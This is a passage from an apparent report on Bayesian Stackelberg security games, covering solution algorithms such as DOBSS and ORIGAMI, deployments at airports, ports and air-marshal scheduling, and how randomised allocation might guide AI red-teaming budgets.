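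The example also depends on probes being effective. Suppose each probe closes its target only 36% of the time, the figure from the earlier calculation of coverage. Then however the evaluator divides its probability, fraud is worth at least 2.56 to the opportunist and malware at most 2, so the opportunist always chooses fraud. By the same reasoning, the specialist always chooses malware. Since the evaluator can't change either type's choice, it gains nothing by randomising. It should put its one probe where it prevents more damage, which is on malware if *p* is below 5/6 and on fraud if *p* is above 5/6.

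### What happens at a tie

Both candidate solutions lie exactly on a switching point. At *x* = 1/4 the specialist expects 0.75 from either target, and the loss of 1.5 assumes that it picks fraud. This assumption is part of the standard definition of a solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Kiekintveld, Jain, Pita and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, define it by three conditions:

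- The leader's commitment gives it the highest payoff available, taking into account how the follower would respond to every other commitment.
- The follower makes a best response to every commitment, including those that the leader does not choose.
- When several responses are equally good for the follower, it chooses the one that is best for the leader.

For a game with several follower types, *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) calls the solution a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium.

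A weak Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader, would be the more cautious choice, but it does not always exist. In the fraud example, if the specialist attacked malware when indifferent, the loss at *x* = 1/4 would be 1.8 for *p* = 0.7. The evaluator could get arbitrarily close to 1.5 by lowering *x* slightly (at 0.24 the loss is 1.52), but no value of *x* would reach it, so there would be no best commitment.

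### One linear program for each target

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. Computers solve linear programs quickly, even with thousands of variables. The evaluator's loss is a linear function of the allocation while each attacker's target stays fixed, but it jumps when an attacker changes target, so the full problem is not a linear program.

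For each target, the method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 finds the evaluator's best random allocation that makes that target the attacker's best response. The evaluator then uses the best of these allocations.

If the opportunist is the only attacker type, the evaluator solves one linear program for each target. To make the opportunist attack fraud, the evaluator minimises its own loss, 2(1 − *x*), subject to 4(1 − *x*) ≥ 2*x*. The solution is *x* = 2/3, with a loss of 0.67. To make the opportunist attack malware, the evaluator minimises 10*x* subject to 2*x* ≥ 4(1 − *x*). The solution is again *x* = 2/3, but the loss is 6.67. In both solutions the opportunist is indifferent between the two targets, and the programs differ only in which one they assume it attacks. The evaluator keeps the first solution because its loss is lower.

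In general, let *x*(*i*) be the probability of allocation *i*. If the attacker picks target *j* when the evaluator is using allocation *i*, the evaluator gets *R*(*i*, *j*) and the attacker gets *C*(*i*, *j*). The program for target *j* is then:

- maximise the sum of *x*(*i*)*R*(*i*, *j*) over all allocations *i*,
- subject to Σ *x*(*i*)*C*(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σ *x*(*i*)*C*(*i*, *k*) for every other target *k*,
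- where the probabilities *x*(*i*) are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The calculation can ignore attackers who randomise, because once the evaluator's odds are fixed, mixing two targets never gains an attacker more than attacking the better one. A program has no solution if no odds would make its target the attacker's best choice.

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, give a geometric picture of the method. Each mixed strategy is a point in a space, and the attacker's best responses divide that space into regions. Each linear program searches one region. With two allocations, the space is the line from 0 to 1, and the opportunist's best response changes at 2/3. With three allocations, the space is a triangle.

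When there are two types, the evaluator has to assume a target for each of them. The fraud example has four combinations.

| Opportunist attacks | Specialist attacks | Range of *x* | Lowest loss if *p* = 0.7 | Lowest loss if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fraud | fraud | 0 to 1/4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| fraud | malware | 1/4 to 2/3 | 1.80 | 0.97 |
| malware | fraud | none | – | – |
| malware | malware | 2/3 to 1 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

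The third combination is impossible, because the opportunist switches to malware only above 2/3 and by then the specialist has already left fraud.

### Merging the types into one attacker

The Harsanyi transformation turns a game with several follower types into a game with one. The merged follower chooses a plan with one action for each type, such as "if I am an opportunist, attack fraud; if I am a specialist, attack malware". *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) calls such a plan an action profile. The plan's payoff is the average of the payoffs each type would get from its action, weighted by the prior.

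For *p* = 0.7, the fraud example becomes the table below. Each cell gives the evaluator's loss, then the merged attacker's gain. Each column heading gives the opportunist's target, then the specialist's.

| | Fraud, fraud | Fraud, malware | Malware, fraud | Malware, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe fraud** | 0, 0 | 3, 0.9 | 7, 1.4 | 10, 2.3 |
| **Probe malware** | 2, 3.1 | 1.4, 2.8 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

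In the second column, for instance, probing for fraud stops the opportunist. The specialist, who appears 30% of the time, gains 3 from malware, and the evaluator loses 10. On average, the attacker gains 0.9 and the evaluator loses 3.

The merged attacker can pick a different target for each type, unlike the average attacker in the earlier example, who had to pick one. The merged attacker's best plan therefore contains each type's best response. At *x* = 1/4 the first two columns both give the merged attacker 2.325, because the specialist is tied between its targets in those columns.

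The evaluator can now use the method for a single follower, but each added type multiplies the number of columns by the number of targets. With 10 targets and six types, there are a million plans, each requiring its own linear program. The 18 targets and five types from earlier would give about 1.9 million. In the merged game, each program also needs constraints comparing its plan with all the others. The evaluator can shrink the programs by checking each type's best response separately, as in the table of four combinations, but the number of programs stays the same.

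### How DOBSS avoids listing every plan

Paruchuri and colleagues developed DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), the algorithm that ARMOR used at the Los Angeles airport. DOBSS replaces the list of plans with binary variables. For each type *l* and target *j*, the variable *q*ₗ(*j*) equals 1 if that type attacks that target and 0 if it does not. The fraud example needs four of these variables. Ten targets and six types need 60, compared with a million columns in the merged game.

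The algorithm maximises the evaluator's average payoff,

Σ *p*ₗ *R*ₗ(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) *q*ₗ(*j*),

where the sum covers every type, allocation and target, and *p*ₗ is the prior probability of type *l*. A term counts only if its switch is on. In the fraud example with *p* = 0.7, *x* = 1/4 and both types switched to fraud, the sum is −(0.7 × 2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 2 × 0.75), or −1.5.

With nothing to limit the switches, the answer would be absurd. The evaluator would always probe fraud, both types would attack fraud anyway, and the loss would be 0. The best-response constraint prevents this. For every type and every target, it requires that

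0 ≤ *a*ₗ − Σ *C*ₗ(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) ≤ (1 − *q*ₗ(*j*)) *M*.

The sum in the middle is type *l*'s expected gain from target *j*. The variable *a*ₗ ends up equal to that type's best expected gain, and *M* is a large constant.

When *x* = 1/2, the specialist gains 0.5 from attacking fraud and 1.5 from attacking malware. The left half of the constraint requires *a* to be at least as large as both gains, so at least 1.5. If the malware switch is on, the right half limits *a* to at most 1.5, so *a* = 1.5. If the fraud switch were on instead, the right half would limit *a* to at most 0.5, which contradicts the left half. The constraint therefore rules out fraud, even though the evaluator would prefer the specialist to attack it.

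The constant *M* turns off the right half for targets that the type does not attack. It must be at least as large as the biggest possible gap between a type's best target and its worst. In the fraud example the biggest gap is 4, which the opportunist faces when *x* = 0. Setting *M* to 1 would wrongly exclude every *x* at which either type has a preference stronger than 1. That would leave only *x* = 1/2, and for *p* = 0.7 the evaluator would accept a loss of 2.2 instead of 1.5. An enormous *M* also causes trouble, because software usually accepts a switch that is within a tiny rounding error of 1. If *M* is a billion and the error is a millionth, their product is a thousand, so the constraint would hardly restrict anything.

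The one remaining obstacle is that the objective is not linear, because it multiplies two unknowns, *x*(*i*) and *q*ₗ(*j*). Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, *z*ₗ(*i*, *j*), which is the probability that the evaluator uses allocation *i* and type *l* attacks target *j*. Each type has its own table of *z* values. This is the opportunist's table when *x* = 1/4 and the opportunist attacks fraud.

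| | Attacks fraud | Attacks malware |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe fraud** | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Probe malware** | 3/4 | 0 |

Further constraints make these tables match the products they replace. The entries of each table add up to 1, and all the probability lies in the column whose switch is on. The row totals must also be the same in every type's table, because the evaluator commits to one set of odds before it knows which type it will face. Without this last constraint, it could use 2/3 against opportunists and 1/4 against specialists, and its average loss for *p* = 0.7 would be only 0.92. Not knowing the attacker's type therefore raises the evaluator's average loss from 0.92 to 1.5.

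The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is linear except that some variables must be whole numbers. Paruchuri and colleagues proved that this program has the same best solution as the merged game. For 10 targets, six types and one probe, their formulas give 600 *z* variables, 60 switches and 372 constraints.

In *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, Letchford (2013) gives a slightly simpler version that needs no *M*. For each type *l*, each target *j* and every alternative *k*, it requires that

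Σ *z*ₗ(*i*, *j*) [*C*ₗ(*i*, *j*) − *C*ₗ(*i*, *k*)] ≥ 0.

If the type does not attack *j*, all the *z* values in that column are 0 and the condition holds automatically. If the opportunist attacks fraud, the condition becomes 4(1 − *x*) − 2*x* ≥ 0, or *x* ≤ 2/3, which gives the same switching point as before.

The 60 switches can still be set in a million ways, since each of the six types has one of its ten switches on. Standard software avoids trying them all by using branch and bound, which fixes a few switches, calculates the best result that could still follow, and drops the whole branch if that result is worse than a solution it already has. Suppose it has found the solution with a loss of 1.5 in the fraud example with *p* = 0.7. If it now switches the opportunist to malware, *x* must be at least 2/3, and opportunists alone contribute at least 0.7 × 6.67, or 4.67, to the expected loss.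 It can drop that branch without considering the specialist. With six types, one such step can remove 100,000 of the million combinations.

### How fast DOBSS was in tests

Paruchuri and colleagues compared DOBSS with older methods on random games in which a guard patrols two of several houses and a robber, who may be one of up to 14 types, picks a house to rob. The researchers averaged the running times over 20 games of each size and stopped any run after 30 minutes.

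| Houses | One linear program per plan | DOBSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 types in about 1,000 seconds | 14 types in under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | up to 7 types in 30 minutes | 14 types in under 10 seconds |
| 4 | up to 5 types in 30 minutes | 14 types in under 400 seconds |

The comparison favored the older method, because the times left out the work of merging the types. But DOBSS also slowed down sharply. Nearly all the games took more than 30 minutes once there were more than 12 types with five houses, or more than eight with seven. A modern computer would be much faster than the Pentium 4 used in these tests, but that would raise the limit by only a few types. The robbers were also random variations on one basic robber, so the times may not apply to attackers who differ as much as a fraudster and a malware writer.

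The closest rival method was ASAP, a heuristic that allows only a limited set of probabilities. It took 62% longer than DOBSS on games with five to seven houses, and in about a fifth of the seven-house games it found no solution although one existed. The researchers also calculated the best Nash equilibrium, which leaves out the advantage of committing first. This did not lower the guard's payoff with two or three houses, but lowered it by almost 8% with four.

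Letchford wrote in 2013 that DOBSS was still too slow for many settings. He pointed to a 2011 method by Manish Jain and others that breaks the game into many smaller ones and can handle larger cases.

### Coverage instead of allocations

DOBSS reduces the number of columns but still needs a row for every possible allocation. This is no problem with one probe, but the number of rows grows quickly as probes are added. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues note that there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to assign 10 guards to 100 targets, whereas the Los Angeles airport had roughly 800 possible assignments. In their tests, even with a single attacker type, DOBSS took almost five minutes on average for five guards and 20 targets, which allow 15,504 allocations.

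The solution is to choose each target's coverage directly, meaning the probability that it is probed. Two mixed strategies are equivalent in a security game if each target has the same coverage under both, so for 100 targets the evaluator only has to choose 100 numbers between 0 and 1 whose total is no more than the number of probes.

The evaluator also has to turn these coverage probabilities back into actual allocations. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues proved that this is always possible when any probe can go to any target. Suppose two probes should give four targets coverage of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The evaluator can lay four segments of those lengths end to end from 0 to 2, draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and probe the two targets whose segments contain *u* and *u* + 1. It then probes targets 1 and 2 with probability 0.4, targets 1 and 3 with probability 0.4, and targets 2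 and 4 with probability 0.2. Target 2, for example, gets 0.4 + 0.2, its required 0.6. No segment is longer than 1, so the two probes never land on the same target.

With one attacker type, ORIGAMI, a method from Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, is even faster. It raises coverage of the attacker's favorite target until that target is no more attractive than the next one. It then raises coverage of both, keeping them equally attractive, adds the third when they fall to its level, and continues until the probes run out. For the opportunist, fraud is worth 4 and malware 2. Half a probe on fraud makes the two equally attractive, and dividing the other half so that they stay equal gives totals of 2/3 on fraud and 1/3 on malware.

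ORIGAMI never uses the evaluator's own payoffs. It only requires that covering a target always helps the evaluator and hurts the attacker. So against a single known type, an evaluator with wrong damage estimates would still find the right odds, but with two types the estimates matter. In the fraud example, each type has its own ideal *x*, and the damage figures of 2 and 10 determine how large *p* must be before the evaluator should use the opportunist's ideal *x*.

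An evaluator can use coverage with several attacker types by giving each type its own switches and having all types face the same coverage. With 18 targets and five specialist teams, there are 8,568 ways to assign the teams, so DOBSS would need 771,120 *z* variables for five types. The combined version needs 18 coverage numbers, 90 switches and a few payoff variables.

Coverage is harder to work with when one unit of effort covers several targets, as when an air marshal flies out and back or one repair blocks two kinds of misuse. Suppose one probe can cover targets 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together. It cannot give targets 1 and 3 half coverage each without also covering target 2. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues extend their program to handle constraints like this, and resources that can cover only some targets, such as a tester who knows only biology. But under more complicated constraints,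 the program can return coverage that no mixture of real allocations could produce.

### Why several types are hard

In *Catcher-Evader Games*, Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) prove that the compact form does not remove the difficulty of having several types. For a single type who attacks one target, solving one linear program per target takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. With several types the problem remains NP-hard, even if each type attacks only one target, so no polynomial-time method exists unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP).

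Li and colleagues' proof turns a logic puzzle into a security game. The puzzle is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A condition might be "A is true or B is false". In the game, each variable has two targets, one for "true" and one for "false", and fully covering a target rules that value out. The defender has as many guards as variables.

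The defender earns a reward from some attacker types for each target it covers with certainty. Other types do enormous damage if the defender puts any coverage on both targets of a pair, or on all the targets that could make one of the conditions hold. The defender can collect the full reward only if its coverage corresponds to a solution to the puzzle. A fast method for solving all such games would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly.

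The proof uses more than three attacker types for every variable, so it does not apply to an evaluator with a handful of types. For any fixed number of types, solving one program per plan takes polynomial time. With 18 targets, two types mean 324 small linear programs and three types mean 5,832, which a computer can solve easily. Having few targets also helps. In a game with two targets and one probe, 20 types produce more than a million plans but at most 20 switching points, so there are at most 21 ranges to check.

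If the exact answer takes too long to compute, an evaluator might settle for a simple approximation, for which Letchford shows a guarantee. The evaluator finds the best commitment against each type alone, tests each one against the whole mix of types, and keeps the best. In the fraud example, the two candidates are 2/3 and 1/4, so this method finds the exact answer for every *p*. In general, it guarantees only the best possible payoff divided by the number of types, with payoffs measured upwards from the worst outcome. With *p* = 0.7 in the fraud example, the worst loss is 10 and the best is 1.5, so the method guarantees a payoff of half of 8.5, or a loss of at most 5.75.

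Letchford also proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee substantially more than this in every game, unless P = NP. The proof covers general Bayesian games, in which the leader's actions can affect payoffs in any way, so it leaves open whether security games have better approximations. It is also a worst-case result, and an evaluator can always check a particular answer against the bound from branch and bound.

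An evaluator with no prior might prefer to minimise its loss against the worst type. This is easy in the fraud example, where *x* = 1/4 limits the loss to 1.5 whichever type attacks. In general it is harder than using a prior. Letchford proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish games in which the leader can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 from those in which it can guarantee only 0, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of any quality unless P = NP.

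### If attackers do not see the odds

Li and colleagues suggest that a Nash equilibrium may be a better model when attackers cannot learn the defender's odds over time. They prove that in these games any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attackers, so the two sides need not have the same equilibrium in mind. Their algorithm for finding an equilibrium needed few steps in experiments, but they could not prove that it is always fast. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) lists the existence of a fast algorithm as an open question for simple security games with several attacker types. The difficulty is reversed in ordinary two-player games, where the best commitment is easy to compute and a Nash equilibrium is apparently hard.

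In the Nash equilibrium of the fraud example, the evaluator is willing to randomise only if probing either target saves it the same amount, which happens when five sixths of the attacks are on fraud. If *p* is below 5/6, all the opportunists and some of the specialists attack fraud, so the specialists must be indifferent between the two targets and *x* is 1/4. If *p* is above 5/6, some opportunists attack malware and *x* is 2/3. The evaluator's loss is 1.67 in both cases, more than it would lose by committing. But its odds are the same as under the best commitment unless *p* is between 5/6 and 31/36, so outside that range the evaluator does not need to know whether attackers can see its odds.

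## Results from airports, ports and software testing

Security agencies have planned patrols with Stackelberg games since 2007, and in 2026 a researcher adapted the method to finding software flaws. Agencies have shown that they can build patrol systems this way and use them every day, but there is much less evidence that the systems prevented attacks. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe them as having a proven record of success.

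### Checkpoints and dog patrols in Los Angeles

Before August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport ran one vehicle checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and chose its location from a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. Anyone who recorded the sequence could work out which roads would have no checkpoint on a given date. The police wanted a random schedule, and researchers at the University of Southern California built ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to produce one. ARMOR chose where and when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). From November 2007 it also assigned dog teams to terminals.

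In the checkpoint game, each attacker type either chooses a road to attack through or does not attack. The types differ in aims, money and skill, and might be terrorists, smugglers or ordinary criminals. The police wanted at least four types, but the number used was confidential.

The researchers obtained the payoffs by questioning security experts. A road's payoffs depended on the chance that a checkpoint there would catch the attacker, the damage an attack by that road could do, and the attacker's capability. Heavy traffic makes a car harder to catch, so the researchers also included traffic volumes by time of day. An attacker who is caught may still gain from the publicity, so the attacker's gains do not simply equal the police's losses.

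The probabilities of the attacker types are harder to trace. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, treats them as known. Its example has a 20% chance of a well-financed attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur, but the paper does not explain how the police or anyone else arrived at the real figures.

Officers could override the schedule by forcing a checkpoint, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of time slots. Suppose ARMOR must place checkpoints on two of three roads, and it picks A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. An officer who forbids C leaves only A and B, and doing this often would make the schedule predictable again. ARMOR therefore warned officers when they forced a combination it would rarely choose or forbade one it would often choose, but left the decision to them.

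*Security Applications* (Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, 2009) reports that officers rarely used these options, but that having them helped the police trust the system. The police disliked an early version that planned the dog patrols in great detail, and preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events. AI evaluators would probably need similar freedom, for example when a tip about a new jailbreak arrives halfway through a test.

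### What the airport evaluations measured

The researchers compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform schedules, which gave every option the same probability. With one checkpoint and a 90% chance that the attacker was the second of two types, ARMOR's schedule scored −1.72 for the police and the uniform schedule scored −2.11. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on a uniform one. On one Friday, for example, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47.

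These scores use the same payoffs and assumptions about attackers that ARMOR uses to choose its schedule. No other schedule could have scored higher by this measure, so the comparison cannot test whether the payoffs are right. If they are right, the comparison indicates how much the police would lose by ignoring them.

When Pita and colleagues raised the probability of the second type from 10% to 90%, ARMOR's odds barely changed. This stability helps a police force that is unsure of its prior, but it may not hold in other games. In the earlier example with fraud and malware, the evaluator's best odds also stay the same over a wide range, but they jump once the chance of an opportunist passes about 86%.

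In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) tested how much the schedule depended on the payoffs by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This was a mild test because it kept the losses from different attacks in the same proportion. In the fraud example, multiplying only one of the losses by four would change how sure the evaluator must be before it switches, but multiplying both would not. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

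In other experiments, paid volunteers played an attacker in a game called "pirates and treasure". They knew the payoffs and, depending on the condition, saw anywhere from none to all of the defender's odds. ARMOR's method beat uniform odds in every condition, often by a wide margin. But the volunteers did not always choose the best attack, and some newer strategies that exploited their mistakes did better than ARMOR's.

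In January 2009, officers found guns in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints and made five arrests. One stop turned up 22 weapons. Taylor and colleagues call the figures encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many guns got through, and a larger budget had also let the police begin staffing several checkpoints at once, which should lead to more gun finds on almost any schedule.

### Why a quiet airport proves little

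A random schedule is mainly meant to deter attacks. To measure deterrence directly, the police would have to know how many attacks would have happened without the schedule, which Taylor and colleagues consider generally impossible.

Attacks on airports are also so rare that their absence is weak evidence that a schedule works. Suppose an airport on its old schedule would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of five years without an attack then rises only from 78% to 88%. Someone who was initially 50% sure that the new schedule worked should be about 53% sure after five years without an attack.

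Switching ARMOR on and off to compare the results would be impractical and could put travellers at risk. Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing how many suspects the police catch at checkpoints with how many they catch by other means. If checkpoint catches rose after the police adopted ARMOR and other catches did not, the new schedule would probably explain some of the rise. But the police treat those statistics as sensitive, and researchers could not get them.

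Most of the remaining evidence is expert opinion. A senior airport police officer told Congress that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR, and a group of Israeli transport security experts called the system a key part of the airport's defences. Such experts would probably notice an obvious flaw, but they cannot observe deterrence either. Kiekintveld and Tambe also helped both to build ARMOR and to evaluate it.

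Researchers can run better tests where offences are common. In the lecture *Game Theory and Security*, Tambe (2022) reports a 21-day trial on trains in Los Angeles that compared patrols planned with game theory to patrols based on expert judgement, under the same conditions. The researchers counted captures, warnings and violations per half hour. An airport could not run such a trial for terrorist attacks, because it would probably record none with either kind of patrol.

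### Air marshals and a thousand flights

The Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) in October 2009. The service has far too few marshals to cover every flight. Tambe gives the example of 20 marshals and 1,000 flights, which allow about 10⁴¹ possible assignments. DOBSS requires a list of every possible assignment, and no computer could list that many.

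To avoid considering every possible assignment at once, IRIS starts with a few and finds the best probability of using each. It then adds an unused assignment that would improve the result and solves the problem again, stopping when no further assignment would help. The final schedule uses only about 1,000 assignments but is as good as one chosen from the full list.

Collecting the payoffs was harder. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues say that a game of this size may need thousands or even hundreds of thousands of numbers. They broke the questions for experts into simpler parts and had software calculate much of the rest, but the work was still laborious. The 360 payoffs for 18 kinds of AI misuse and five attacker types seem manageable by comparison, but the evaluator will probably have more trouble finding anyone who knows what they are.

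Tambe reports that IRIS produced better schedules than an expert human scheduler over six months. The comparison did not measure the number of attacks.

### Coast guard patrols and attackers who make mistakes

The US Coast Guard began using PROTECT, its system for planning port patrols, in Boston in 2011. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Coast Guard considered the Boston deployment a success. According to the Coast Guard, the system removed the patterns found in earlier schedules and sent more patrols to the most valuable sites. Tambe reports a 350% rise in the defender's expected payoff.

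That percentage means little, because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. A rise from 1 to 4.5 is a 350% increase. Adding 10 to every payoff would not change anyone's best choice, but the same improvement would then be from 11 to 14.5, a 32% increase.

The main change from ARMOR concerns how attackers choose. ARMOR assumes that each attacker type always picks its best target, however small the advantage. *PROTECT*, a paper on the Coast Guard system, lists the departure from perfect rationality as its first innovation. The system instead uses quantal response, a model in which attackers favour better options but do not always choose the best. If *U*ⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *j*, the probability that it attacks *j* is

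*q*ⱼ = exp(*λU*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*λU*ₖ),

where the sum covers every target *k*. The number *λ* measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. At *λ* = 0 it picks every target with equal probability, and as *λ* grows its behaviour approaches a perfect best response. With two targets and *λ* = 1, an attacker picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more.

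The change matters because the best commitment against a perfect attacker often leaves that attacker indifferent between targets. If every attacker in the fraud and malware example is a perfect opportunist, the evaluator's best plan is to probe fraud two thirds of the time. Its expected loss is 0.67, assuming the opportunist breaks the tie by picking fraud. Under quantal response, the opportunist attacks each target half the time, whatever the value of *λ*, and the same plan has an expected loss of 3.67.

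If *λ* is 1, the evaluator does best to probe fraud only about 30% of the time. Malware is then clearly the worse choice for the opportunist, who picks it about one time in ten, and the expected loss is 1.56. The evaluator gives up some protection against fraud to reduce the chance that the attacker mistakenly chooses malware, which would cause a large loss.

Quantal response requires more information. The evaluator's own losses affect the best odds even with only one attacker type, which isn't true when attackers are perfect. Somebody also has to estimate *λ* from real people's choices, and a value estimated from laboratory volunteers may not fit terrorists or jailbreakers. The right value of *λ* also depends on the units of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling *λ*.

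### Where the $100 million comes from

Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, and cite two benefit-cost studies from 2020. One, Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, covers airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals to international flights. The other covers ten Coast Guard research projects, including better predictions of hurricane winds and floods. Its median estimate for all ten projects together is about $385 million, with a range from $54 million to $877 million, but most of that may have nothing to do with security games.

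Tambe gives figures of $30 million for ARMOR and $35 million for PROTECT, and indicates a larger benefit for IRIS. If IRIS is worth more than $35 million, the total exceeds $100 million.

The Coast Guard study's methods can count as "saved" both the cost an agency avoids while keeping the same level of security and the value of extra security at the same cost. In the comparison of dog teams, for example, if three well-scheduled teams protect an airport as well as six badly scheduled ones, an analyst could count the cost of three teams as an avoided cost, even if the airport never employed six.

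Farrow and von Winterfeldt found large net benefits in both of their cases but acknowledged large uncertainties about how much the systems reduced risk. They handled these by varying the inputs and running simulations. Because they had to estimate the reduction in risk, the dollar figures are not independent evidence that the systems deterred anyone. The study was also not fully independent of the projects, because von Winterfeldt worked at the research centre through which the Department of Homeland Security had funded the ARMOR research.

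### Dividing a budget for finding flaws in Linux

The closest published use to red teaming is VCAO (Verifier-Centered Agentic Orchestration), a system that searches for security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (Mishra, 2026). An AI model divides a limited budget among parts of the code and among tools. Some tools scan the code for suspicious patterns, while others run it and check for errors. One technique, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crash it.

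The defender in this game decides how much to analyze each piece of code. The attacker chooses a path through the kernel, from something an ordinary program can reach to a goal such as full control of the machine. The three attacker types are a sophisticated, persistent group, an opportunist and an insider. A program based on DOBSS then divides the analysis budget.

The system then runs the tools, updates its estimate of where the flaws are, and solves the game again. Suppose it initially estimates a 10% chance that a file contains a certain flaw, and one tool raises an alert on 60% of files that have the flaw and 20% of files that do not. An alert increases the estimate to 25%, and a clean result lowers it to about 5%. In later rounds, the system can move effort away from code that looks sound. Mishra estimates that a game with 500 files, 50 paths and three types takes under five seconds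 to solve, so the system could revise its plan every ten minutes.

The main test replayed 847 known flaws from 2019 to 2025 on older versions of the kernel. For each method, Mishra added up the severity scores of the confirmed flaws it found and divided the total by the budget.

| Method | Severity found per unit of budget | Hours to first confirmed flaw | False-positive rate at human review |
|---|---|---|---|
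| Equal budget for every file | 0.31 | 14.2 | 42.7% |
| Fuzzing only | 0.42 | 8.4 | 31.4% |
| Reading code only | 0.59 | 9.7 | 47.3% |
| Several AI agents, no game | 0.81 | 5.1 | 24.6% |
| VCAO | 1.13 | 3.2 | 15.1% |

VCAO's yield is 2.7 times that of fuzzing alone and 1.4 times that of the AI agents that do not use the game, which is the fairer comparison. The paper's headline 68% reduction in false positives is also measured against the worst of the other methods. The reduction is 39% against the agents without the game.

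Mishra also removed one component at a time. Yield fell by 31% when the system stopped updating its beliefs about the flaws, and by 25% when it ignored the paths connecting pieces of code. It fell by 21% when Mishra replaced the game with a standard rule that favours options that have done well so far or have seldom been tried. The game seems to help, but learning from test results helped more. The losses from removing each of the six components add up to more than 100%, so their effects overlap and nobody can assign each one a separate share of the gain.

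The replay measured how quickly the system found old flaws and involved no attackers, whereas the game is meant to leave attackers with poor options. Mishra reports that VCAO reduced the attackers' payoff by 68%, compared with 49% for the agents without the game, but calculates both figures from the paper's own model of the attackers. VCAO also divides its budget between targets instead of drawing one allocation at random, so the results don't show whether randomising would help a red team.

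Old flaws are an easy test in one respect, because their descriptions and repairs are public and the AI model may have been trained on them. The system's starting beliefs also come from severity scores and past defects. The paper does not explain whether or how information about the 847 test flaws was kept out of the model's training data or the starting beliefs.

Live tests could have settled this. Mishra says the system also searched recent versions of the kernel and that people reproduced what it found. But both results tables cover only the replay, and the paper does not name or count any new flaws from the live search.

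The three attacker types have even less support. Mishra gives no values or source for their probabilities, and does not test how the results change with different probabilities or only one type. The algorithm is supposed to update the probabilities from observed attacks, but all the experiments ran offline in isolated containers, so there were no attacks to observe.

One author designed the system, chose the rival methods and did the scoring. This doesn't invalidate the results, but it makes independent replication more important. The paper also asserts that the Stackelberg solution works well against attackers who are not fully rational. But PROTECT's designers dropped the assumption of perfect rationality, and the fraud example shows how much harm a small departure from it can do.

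### What carries over to red teaming

The Los Angeles airport has eight entry roads and eight terminals, which seldom change. Kim and colleagues contrast such well-defined targets with the open-ended tasks given to language models, where failures can be subtle or delayed, or emerge only when several models interact. An evaluator can still set a fixed list of forbidden uses for one release and treat each as a target. That makes the game solvable, but the list will be less complete than a list of roads, and one jailbreak may allow several forbidden uses at once.

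The airport also continually drew new schedules. Pita and colleagues published how often the police used each of five checkpoints during one shift over two weeks, in percentages that correspond to 21 placements a week. The police did not use the fourth checkpoint in the first week but used it three times in the second, so somebody who watched only the first week might have concluded that they never used it.

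A developer that draws one allocation per release gets far fewer draws than an airport does. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for example, were about three months apart. A road with no checkpoint in the morning may get one by the afternoon, but a flaw that the red team did not look for can stay open until the next release. Kim and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep testing after release, which would let them draw more often and shorten the time any one flaw stays open.

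The assumption that surveillance is difficult applies least well to AI red-teaming. An attacker at an airport has to watch for days or weeks to learn how likely each location is to be guarded, and risks being noticed. Someone looking for a jailbreak can test the released model directly, often with little effort or expense, and learn which flaws remain.

AI evaluators have an advantage over airport police because many kinds of AI misuse are common. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about fraud detection, where companies see many attacks, can often tell afterwards which alarms were false, and can compare several defences on live data. A developer could do the same for phishing or everyday malware by changing how it divides its testing from one release to the next and comparing the misuse that follows. For biological weapons, it would have the same problem as the airports, because a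 year without an attack would be almost no evidence of whether the testing had worked.

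## What randomising is worth when attackers can try the released model

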